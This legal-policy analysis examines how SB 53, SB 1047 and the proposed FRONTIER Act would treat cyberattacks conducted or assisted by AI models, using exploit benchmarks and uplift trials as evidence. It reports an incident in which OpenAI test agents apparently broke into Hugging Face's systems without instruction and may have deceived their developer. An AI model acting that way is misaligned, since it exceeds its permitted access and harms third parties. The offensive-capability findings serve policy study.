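The word "meaningful" also makes it unclear how to classify attacks by careless people. Suppose a teenager copies commands from a chatbot into a terminal without understanding any of them. The model appears only to assist, because the teenager enters every command. But if the teenager approves each command without thinking, a regulator could say that there was no meaningful human oversight and that the model in effect conducted the attack.

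SB 1047 avoided this problem for critical infrastructure because its cyber item covered a model "conducting" an attack whether or not the attacker was supervising it. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, excludes supervised attacks from its conduct trigger, but its assistance trigger might still apply if the model helped build something new.

### The Hugging Face breach and the duty to disclose it

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, seemingly without express human instruction. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the agents' acts as possible white-collar felonies "if it were human", which is close to SB 53's test for conduct. The break-in caused the harm, which would have been the same if every technique the agents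 used had been public.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose the breach. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the definition of catastrophic risk.

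The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, although the agents may simply have used every available means to finish their task. The evaluation tested hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

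None of these doubts concerns public information. An agent's attack can be the kind of conduct that SB 53 addresses, and the exclusion can be no help to the developer, but the attack can still be too small to report. Arnold and Llerena add that even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a brief summary. They recommend that lawmakers require reports on events that reveal unexpected or advanced capabilities, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

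The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model without requiring an injury. A similar breach would probably be reportable under the Act if a court agreed that the developer had lost control.

### Whether an agent's commands are information

A developer could still argue that the exclusion covers the unsupervised agent, because its whole attack consisted of information that was publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A language model produces only text, and the software around it runs some of that text as commands, so every step of the attack began as model output. If the agent used published tools, many of its commands will closely resemble examples in the tools' manuals.

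SB 53's definition of an AI model gives this argument some support. It describes a system that works out how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Such outputs must include commands as well as answers to questions.

American judges take two main approaches to such disputes. Textualists focus on a statute's words, while purposivists favour the interpretation that advances its purpose (Brannon, 2023, *Statutory Interpretation*). Both use canons of construction, which are default assumptions about how legislatures express themselves. The Congressional Research Service cautions that jurists disagree about whether some canons are valid and when they apply.

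A textualist would probably start with the word "information". The definition of a model refers to outputs in general, while the exclusion refers only to information that a model outputs. If every output were information, the legislature could have excluded anything that a model outputs, and "information" would add nothing. The next exclusion in the list is for "lawful activity of the federal government", so the drafters used the word "activity" when they meant acts. It also makes little sense to call a cyberattack, which is an act against a particular victim, "publicly accessible".

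The developer could correctly reply that computer code is information, since people read, publish and download it. But code also does something when a computer runs it, and a federal appeals court relied on this difference in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was a form of speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program could do.

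The same distinction fits SB 53. When a model shows a person a command, it has provided information, and any harm depends on what the person does with it. When an agent runs the command, the harm comes from the command's effect on the victim's computer, which the copy in the manual doesn't have until someone runs it. The exclusion covers only a risk "from" information, and that wording favours the narrower interpretation.

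The developer's interpretation would also have strange consequences for the other crimes in the same item. Suppose an unsupervised model sent threatening letters to thousands of companies, copying the wording from old extortion cases. Each letter would be information the public could already get in that form. If that were enough to exclude the risk, the law would not cover the model's extortion, because the wording of its threats was already public. The rule in *Farnow* weighs heavily against this result.

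The consequences would be worse under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. On the developer's interpretation, the Secretary might have no power over an agent that was attacking the electricity supply with ordinary tools.

The developer's argument is weaker because the exclusion still has a purpose in SB 53 under the narrower interpretation. It applies to the weapons item, which covers assistance, and it might also apply if a model escaped its developer's control and gave someone published instructions for making a poison.

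Legislative history gives the developer a little more help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the exclusion was a concession to opponents, so a judge need not assume that the legislature wanted it to be narrow. A regulator also cannot rely on the old canon that courts interpret exceptions narrowly, at least in a federal case. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply that canon to exemptions from a federal wage law and gave them a fair reading instead. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful violations of a suspension order a crime, and courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

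This case does not seem close enough for these points to matter. The developer's interpretation is grammatically possible, but it makes the conduct trigger depend on whether an attack was original, which has little to do with how much damage the attack does. A court would probably decide that the exclusion does not cover an agent's own attack.

### Agents that run public tools

Another exclusion in the same list deals more directly with tools. In SB 53, it covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer would have an obvious reason to cite it, because agents commonly run scanners, password crackers and exploit collections that other people wrote. This exclusion is another argument against treating commands as public information. If the public-information exclusion already covered attacks with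 published tools, a developer could avoid the question of whether the model materially contributed.

An unsupervised agent's contribution to an attack is fairly clearly material, because the tools would have done nothing to the victim if the agent had not run them. The agent also picks the target, chooses a tool, interprets the result and decides what to do next.

The exclusion fits better where a model does a small job inside a larger attack. For example, ransomware might spread through a company and encrypt its files, then call a model to translate the ransom note. Almost all the damage would have happened without the model.

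SB 1047's version was more troublesome because it depended on whether the model had materially contributed to what the other software could do, not to the harm. An agent that runs Metasploit without changing it adds nothing to Metasploit's features. A developer could have argued that the exclusion covered any agent that used public tools unmodified, which would have removed much of the conduct trigger.

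A court might have avoided that result by taking a practical view of "ability". Metasploit can't damage a power grid until someone chooses a target and supplies the right settings, so an agent that does both arguably gives the software an ability it lacked. SB 53 makes this argument unnecessary because its exclusion depends on the model's contribution to the harm itself. The FRONTIER Act uses the same test.

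The newer wording has a different weakness. It may add nothing to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which already requires a material contribution to the harm. If the model's part in an attack was trivial, the risk will usually fall outside the definition anyway. Courts are reluctant to treat a clause as redundant, but legislators sometimes repeat a limit to reassure the people it affects.

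### What the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined

Section 2 of the FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, but not "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". A court would start with the ordinary meaning of each, and the results could differ widely.

"Cyber weapon" appears in a list with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Courts often interpret an ambiguous word in light of the words around it, so a developer could argue that the term covers only extremely destructive software, such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. An exploit that gives an attacker access to one server might not qualify. A regulator could answer that the damage threshold already excludes small risks, so "weapon" need not be read narrowly to exclude them.

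The breadth of the term "cyber weapon" matters most for the new exploit. If any working exploit is a cyber weapon, a model that writes one can meet the assistance trigger directly. If only something like a destructive worm qualifies, the regulator would have to show that the exploit helped an attacker to develop the worm. The bill's phrase "development or release" allows for that, but it fits help at a later stage poorly. People talk about releasing a worm, but few would describe using a finished tool to break into one company as releasing a weapon. SB 1047's weapons item, which did not include cyber weapons, referred instead to "creation or use".

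The missing definition of "cyberattack" is less unusual, since SB 1047 and SB 53 don't define the word either. The word could cover stealing data, overloading a website or destroying files. The damage threshold would keep most disputes over its meaning out of court.

Federal officials could settle some of the uncertainty before a court does. The bill would direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, including how developers decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Those rules could describe the cyber skills that developers must test. The largest developers would also need assessments from licensed private organisations. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks, so they might use different definitions of a cyber weapon in practice.

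A court would not have to accept the Under Secretary's view. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation just because a statute is unclear. A definition in the bill itself would be more secure, and the sponsors may still have a chance to add one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

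By the start of December, his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, was revising the bill and might advance it without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The changes described there concern state laws, incident reporting and AI systems that help build new models, not the meaning of "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack".

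## Whether a working exploit is “substantially similar” to a public advisory

Suppose a person attacks a power company with an exploit that a model wrote from a public advisory. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model's help might meet the assistance trigger. The developer could argue that the exclusion applies because the information was already public "in a substantially similar form". The phrase matters less in SB 53, which has no assistance trigger for cyberattacks.

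If a working exploit counts as substantially similar to an advisory, the exclusion covers almost every exploit for a publicly known flaw. Otherwise, it covers little beyond exploits that someone has already published.

### The missing definition

Neither law explains "substantially similar." The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "property" and "affiliate" but not this phrase. Rep. Trahan's office shortened the clause to "publicly accessible information" in its summary of the bill, leaving out similarity.

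California's legislative history is hardly more useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave its paraphrase, "substantially the same form", in a one-line entry in a list of amendments, and repeated it without explanation in its analysis for the Assembly floor vote. The floor analysis also quotes at length from a letter by three business groups that wanted further changes. In the quoted passages, the groups object to the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the whistleblower rules, but not to the exclusion.

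Law firms have mostly repeated the clause without interpreting it, as DLA Piper (2025), Mayer Brown (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* do in their summaries of SB 53's definition. There appears to be no court decision or official guidance on the phrase. A congressional committee could explain it in a report on the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

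### Three possible readings

A court could compare a model's output with a public source in at least three ways:

- Same text or code: the exclusion applies only if someone has published nearly the same words or program.
- Same technical content: it applies if public sources contain the same facts about the flaw and how to exploit it, however they express those facts.
- Same practical use: it applies if the public version would get an attacker about as far for about the same effort.

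The table applies these readings to five things a model might produce.

| Model's output | Same text or code | Same technical content | Same practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit quoted from a public archive | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The same exploit in another programming language | Probably does not apply | Applies | Usually applies |
| A public proof of concept, repaired so that it works | Applies if the repair is small | Depends on what the repair adds | Does not apply |
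| A new exploit written from an advisory or patch | Does not apply | Probably does not apply for an advisory; less clear for a patch | Does not apply |
| An attack that joins several flaws, each with a public exploit | Probably does not apply to the whole attack | Unclear | Usually does not apply |

Comparing code can produce strange results when a model repairs a broken proof of concept. Suppose a public 200-line script fails because one line contains a wrong value, and a model corrects it. The two scripts are almost identical, so a court comparing code would apply the exclusion, even though the correction gave the attacker a working script.

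A developer would go too far in arguing that a patch already contained the information in a new exploit because a specialist could have worked out the exploit from it. A specialist can also work out an exploit from the faulty code itself, which in open-source software is public from the start. If everything an expert could deduce from public material counted as public, the exclusion would cover even zero-days in open-source programs.

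Combined attacks are harder to classify. An attacker often needs one flaw to get into a machine and another to gain full control of it. Exploits for both flaws may be online, even though nobody has published them as a single attack. Joining them can be trivial, or it can take more work than writing either one. A court comparing technical content would have to ask whether the method of joining them included anything unpublished.

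None of the readings fits SB 53 perfectly. The text in AGORA requires the information to be publicly available and to be available in a similar form. If matching facts were enough, the words about form would add nothing. Comparing text or code gives those words a meaning, but a developer would then lose the exclusion whenever its model rephrased a textbook.

Judges know "substantially similar" mainly from copyright law, where they compare how two works express an idea and disregard the idea itself. With software, they often also disregard the parts dictated by the program's function. That method would work badly for exploits, which are dangerous because of their function.

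The clause mentions form, not usefulness, which is an objection to comparing practical use. Legislators can ask for a comparison of effects when they want one. The federal law on designer drugs, for example, compares both a substance's chemical structure and its effect on the nervous system with those of a controlled drug. But "form" can also refer to how finished something is, as in furniture sold in kit form. In that sense, an advisory and an exploit differ in form even if they concern the same flaw.

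The most sensible reading probably requires both the same technical content and a similar degree of readiness for use. Under that reading, a working exploit would rarely be substantially similar to an advisory. A developer would have a better case for similarity if the public source were a nearly finished proof of concept.

A court taking this approach should judge readiness by how much work remains for someone without a foundation model, because a foundation model is not a public source under the clause. Otherwise the exclusion would cover more as models improved. Once a model could turn any advisory into an exploit within minutes, developers could argue that having the advisory was equivalent to having the exploit.

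### Experiments that start from public descriptions

Researchers have partly measured the gap between an advisory and an exploit by counting how many flaws models can exploit when given public descriptions of them. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, mostly in open-source software. The model had a terminal, a web browser and a search engine, and got five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) at least once when given the public description, but only one without it. Each successful exploit cost about $8.80 on average.

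The drop from 13 exploits to one suggests that the descriptions supplied much of what GPT-4 needed. Without a description, it still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those. However, nine other models received the same descriptions and exploited nothing, so the descriptions were not ready-made exploits. GPT-4 either worked out the missing steps or found them elsewhere.

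Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disagreed with the paper's conclusions. He called the agent's access to web search "a critical piece of information" (quoted from the copy of his post on CTFIOT). If GPT-4 found a published exploit and ran it, the result belongs in the first row of the table, not the fourth. Rohlf also noted that the researchers had not released their prompts, the agent's code or the model's outputs, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-4 had done this.

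*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI agents built on GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight results, such as logging in as an administrator or changing the database. The best success rates over five attempts were 25 percent with the public description of the flaw and 13 percent without it, at a cost of $0.60 to $1.70 per task. These figures need some caution because the paper's introduction gives 13 percent as the best rate *with* a description.

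The description made less difference here than in the 2024 experiment, partly because an agent could succeed through a flaw other than the intended one. In one case, an agent had a description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through an easier flaw in the login form, so its attack used little from the advisory. A developer that wants to show what its model derived from a public source therefore needs to check which flaw the model used.

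*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system that tries to automate the whole process. It collects the source code, advisory and patch for a flaw, sets up the vulnerable program, writes an exploit and then writes a test to check that the exploit works. The system reproduced 428 (51 percent) of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project, security specialists spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours each.

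The 51 percent figure combines very different outputs. CVE-Genie reproduces and checks an advisory's proof of concept if there is one, and otherwise works from the code and the patch. Some of the 428 results are therefore nearly copies of published material, while others are new. Ullah and colleagues also count code that reliably triggers a flaw, such as a script that crashes a text-processing library, so some results are closer to proofs of concept than to working exploits.

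*CyberGym* (2025) is larger still, with 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. A model receives a text description of a flaw and the program's code, and must produce a proof of concept. In the original paper, the best combinations of model and agent succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The R Street Institute cites much higher scores from 2026, with 66.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1 percent for its Claude Mythos Preview. Those figures come from a policy commentary, not the benchmark's creators, and newer models may have passed them.

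CyberGym mostly tests the steps before a working exploit. *ExploitGym* tests the next stage, in which a model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit. The benchmark has 898 tasks, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), including some that involve flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent).

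The two benchmarks use different flaws, so the 83 and 17 percent figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that much of the work comes after the proof of concept. This makes it harder to argue that an exploit is substantially similar to public code that only crashes a program, let alone to an advisory.

### Exploits that a model built from patches

A patch is the hardest public source to classify because it contains much more than an advisory. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of how well its models could turn patches into exploits.

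One test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the program before and after the patch. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Claude Opus 4.6 produced one.

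The other test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is closed-source, so the models had to compare machine code, using standard reverse-engineering tools. They also had Microsoft's advisories. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model in the test built a complete exploit.

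These results weaken the claim that a patch already contains the exploit. Opus 4.8 had the same Windows patches, advisories and tools as Mythos Preview and still failed. Human specialists have often needed weeks to write an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. A developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because the patch contained all the necessary facts and Mythos Preview merely reasoned well. On that reading, the exclusion would cover whatever a model could infer from public information, so the most capable models would benefit from it most.

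The experiments do not show that Mythos Preview can carry out a complete attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, and a real attacker would also have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models and switched off the safeguards that ordinary users would face.

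Microsoft's predictions are another reason to think that some of this output was new. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. Researchers and criminals probably spend less time on flaws with such ratings, so public exploits for them are less likely to exist. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether anyone had published exploits for these flaws.

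### New to the model or new to the public

If an exploit was online before a model's training ended, the model may have memorised it. An agent with internet access can also look it up. In either case, a successful test would be poor evidence that the model can write new exploits. The researchers guarded against this in different ways.

| Study | Protection against memory or lookup | Remaining doubt |
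|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended; it exploited 9 of these | The agent could search the web |
| Zhu and colleagues | All 40 flaws date from May and June 2024, probably after GPT-4o's training data ended | The results do not separate flaws with published exploits from those without |
| Ullah and colleagues | The flaws became public after the training data ended for o3, the OpenAI model that writes the exploits | The system uses a published proof of concept if it finds one |
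| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | No internet; the researchers withheld the advisory, the finder's code and Mozilla's own test for the flaw | They do not compare the flaws' dates with the models' training data |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | No internet; all 21 flaws date from after the models' training data ended | Few flaws, and only Anthropic's models |

The Windows test has the best controls. Mythos Preview could not have reproduced those exploits from its training data or looked them up, so it must have developed them itself.

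Even perfect controls would not settle the legal question, because the exclusion compares a model's output with publicly available information, not with what the model had access to. Suppose a model develops an exploit on its own, but a researcher posted a nearly identical one on a blog the week before. The exclusion could still apply. Copyright law is different, because someone who independently writes the same thing has not copied it.

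If VulnCheck's 2025 estimate that 26 percent of flaws have public exploits also applied to CVE-Genie's 841 flaws, about 219 would have had an exploit to copy, and at least about 209 of its 428 successes would have had none. The true minimum is probably lower, because CVE-Genie uses well-documented open-source projects, for which researchers probably publish exploits more often.

A developer could get better evidence with fairly little effort by searching the main public archives for each exploit that a model produced in testing, recording the closest match and noting whether that match worked. This would show how much of the model's output was copied, repaired or new. None of these studies appears to have done this systematically.

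### Zero-days and the date that matters

Models also find undisclosed flaws. Work on CyberGym uncovered 34 zero-days. The security company Forescout used AI models to find four in OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi, including one that Forescout's staff had missed in an earlier manual review. A later benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses 920 flaws to test the whole sequence, from discovering a flaw to writing a proof of concept and a patch.

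The exclusion should not cover an exploit for a zero-day until someone publicly discloses the flaw. After that, a developer can at least argue that the exploit is substantially similar to public information, and the argument becomes strong once a working exploit is public. The result can therefore depend on which date a court uses to decide what was public.

SB 53 doesn't specify when to compare a model's output with public information. But it covers information that a model "outputs" if the information "is" publicly accessible, and the present tense suggests making the comparison at the time of the output. That is also the fairest choice after an attack, because it shows what the model gave the attacker that the attacker could not have found elsewhere at the time. Under this approach, Rapid7's free BlueKeep exploit, released in September 2019, would be irrelevant to an attack that a model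 had helped with in June 2019.

Using the date of a later investigation or trial would favour developers too much. Security companies study major attacks and often publish detailed accounts of the exploits, so the exploits used in the worst attacks would be the most likely to become public information afterwards. Using the later date could occasionally hurt a developer, because public material can disappear. In March 2021, for example, GitHub removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server.

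Even the date of disclosure can be unclear. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before users receive them, by a median of 19 days for the patches in Anthropic's test. During that time, anyone can study the fix while nearly all Firefox users still have the flaw. A developer could argue that the information became public when the code changed, and a regulator could argue that it became public when the advisory was published.

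A developer assessing a model before release must instead consider outputs that do not exist yet. Even if every exploit the model wrote in testing is now online, that does not show that the exclusion covers the risk. A model that can turn this month's patches into exploits within hours can probably do the same with next year's, and nobody can have published exploits for flaws that nobody has found. The developer should therefore ask what would be public when a future user requests the exploit. In the first hours after a patch, that will usually be the patch and a short advisory.

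## How counterfactual uplift is measured and who judges it

A developer can search public archives for a match to its model's exploits to learn whether the information was available elsewhere, but the search will not show whether an attack would have happened without the model. Both questions matter under SB 53 because the exclusion depends on availability, while the requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm depends on causation. Four hypothetical attacks using BlueKeep show how the answers can differ.

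| Was the exploit information public? | The attack would probably have happened anyway | The attack probably depended on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | October 2019: an experienced criminal gets Rapid7's free module from a chatbot instead of downloading it | July 2019: a beginner writes an exploit after a model translates and explains the Chinese slides |
| No | June 2019: a spy agency that already has an exploit uses a model's version instead | June 2019: a beginner uses an exploit that a model wrote from the patch |

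A test based only on public availability could exclude the help with the slides, even though the attack depended on it, and would count the help to the spy agency, even though it changed nothing. A test based only on causation would count the help with the slides and exclude the help to the spy agency.

Researchers often use the term "uplift study" for a study of what a model adds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify the study's design or the quantity being estimated. "Twenty percent uplift" could mean that more people succeed or that the same people finish sooner, and either result is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

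### How the baseline changes the result

The simplest measure compares success rates:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline

Suppose 1,000 inexperienced attackers each try to break into a similar company, and 5 percent succeed with the internet alone, 15 percent with the internet and an older open-weight model, and 40 percent with a new frontier model.

| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Successes with the frontier model | Uplift | Ratio |
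|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 50 | 400 | 35 percentage points | 8 times |
| Internet and older open-weight model | 150 | 400 | 25 percentage points | 2.7 times |

Both results are correct. A company deciding whether to withhold the new model needs the 25-point figure, because attackers who couldn't get the new model would use the older one. A legislature that wants to know how much AI has changed the risk needs the 35-point figure. A company that wants its model to look safe could honestly report the 25-point figure.

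Success rates also don't measure savings in time and money. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network without planting a route into it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, so their success rates were equal. But the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

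AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test did not measure how much either model could help a human attacker, so it is more relevant to the conduct trigger than to an assistance trigger.

### RAND's trial with human attackers

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some of them and not to others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI tools, and the other half were in control groups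 without AI.

The participants tried to break into practice systems. Their tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers arranged these tasks into three complete attack chains. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

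AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Public sources cover basic skills better than any other part of an attack, so a developer could argue that the exclusion applies to much of the help that made the most difference to novices.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these results were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would have made the AI group look slower, and the real time saving could be larger.

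The trial is weak evidence that AI gives attackers no help. Dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves small groups. If each group of novices had 40 members, an 18-point difference would be about seven people. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using a model without working safeguards might have gained more.

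The results were also soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process hung.

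The retest suggests that a novice who would almost certainly have failed a hard challenge with a 2025 chatbot could now hand the work to an agent, but it had no human participants, so it is not a second uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need someone else to write the malicious code, even for a known flaw. An agent can now write it on demand. The practice systems had no defenders, so the same agent might do much worse against a company watching for attacks.

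The retest also illustrates the uncertainty over what counts as "meaningful human oversight" in SB 53, since a person who only restarts a frozen program does little to supervise the attack.

Records of real misuse are more realistic than practice challenges but have no control group. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) gives further results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year studied. The least-skilled users averaged about 16 attack techniques, and the most skilled about 20. Both results are consistent with AI making unskilled attackers more dangerous, but neither shows what those attackers would have managed without it.

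### Estimating the cost of each phase

An evaluator can ask which parts of an attack a model makes easier, instead of whether the whole attack succeeds. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this at Google DeepMind, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They compare it with the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, except that their basket contains typical cyberattacks.

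The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven general types of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided attacks into phases, from studying the target to stealing data or doing damage. They used Mandiant's incident records and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the phases that demand the most time, effort or skill.

An evaluator then tests a model on those bottlenecks. The measurements include how long the model takes compared with a person or ordinary software, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets. The aim is to combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score means the model could reduce attackers' costs more.

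Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI models at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the method is now more useful than that finding.

The method's main weakness is that nobody can observe most attackers' costs directly, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that estimates of them are subjective. But it prevents the common mistake of assuming that a large saving on one task reduces the cost of the whole attack by the same proportion. The next table uses invented costs for an attack on one company.

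| Phase | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Writing an exploit | $5,000 | $50 |
| Moving through the network and doing damage | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Whole attack | $10,000 | $5,050 |

The model makes the exploit 100 times cheaper but cuts the cost of the attack by only about half, because the attacker still has to pay for everything else.

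### Whether a cheaper attack is a material contribution

One supporter of SB 1047 on LessWrong took "materially contributed" to mean that the catastrophe would not have happened without the model. The supporter thought that a model that halved a terrorist's costs by giving more useful information than the internet probably would not count, because a determined terrorist would have paid twice as much. A model that cut the costs a hundredfold probably would count, as would one that gave advice no human expert would agree to give.

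This was an informal reading, not a rule from a court. The supporter had discussed the basics of negligence law with a law professor but noted that "materially contributing" was less established than "reasonable care".

In the invented attack above, the model probably contributed materially if a court considers the cost of the exploit, but probably not if it considers the cost of the whole attack. Savings of this size on one task are realistic. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, the automated system CVE-Genie reproduced flaws for less than 1/300 of what human specialists would have cost. Since the statute concerns the model's contribution to the harm, a court should probably consider the cost of the whole attack.

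The reading is most convincing for the supporter's main example, a terrorist set on making a biological weapon. It is less convincing for criminals who attack for profit, because they care whether an attack earns more than it costs. If an attack would earn $3,000 and costs $4,000, halving the cost makes it profitable, but a hundredfold cut from $1 million to $10,000 might change nothing.

Cheaper attacks can also bring in people who couldn't previously afford to try. The number of successful attacks depends on how many attackers there are, how many targets each one tries and how often they succeed. If a model doubles all three, there are eight times as many successful attacks, even though the success rate only doubles.

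More attacks may not mean more catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, because a single incident has to reach the law's damage threshold.

Still, more attacks create more chances for a single very large incident, perhaps an accidental one. If each attack had a 1-in-100,000 chance of spreading out of control, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 1 percent with 1,000 attacks and 18 percent with 20,000. A developer that considers only whether its model helps one determined attacker would miss this risk.

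### Open-weight models and the moving baseline

In the example of 1,000 attackers, the older open-weight model had a success rate of 15 percent. Suppose a new open-weight model later reaches 40 percent. The frontier model's uplift over the best free alternative falls from 25 points to zero, even though the frontier model hasn't changed and companies are in more danger. Its uplift over the internet alone is still 35 points.

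In July 2026, AISI estimated how quickly this happens. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI's harder test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model.

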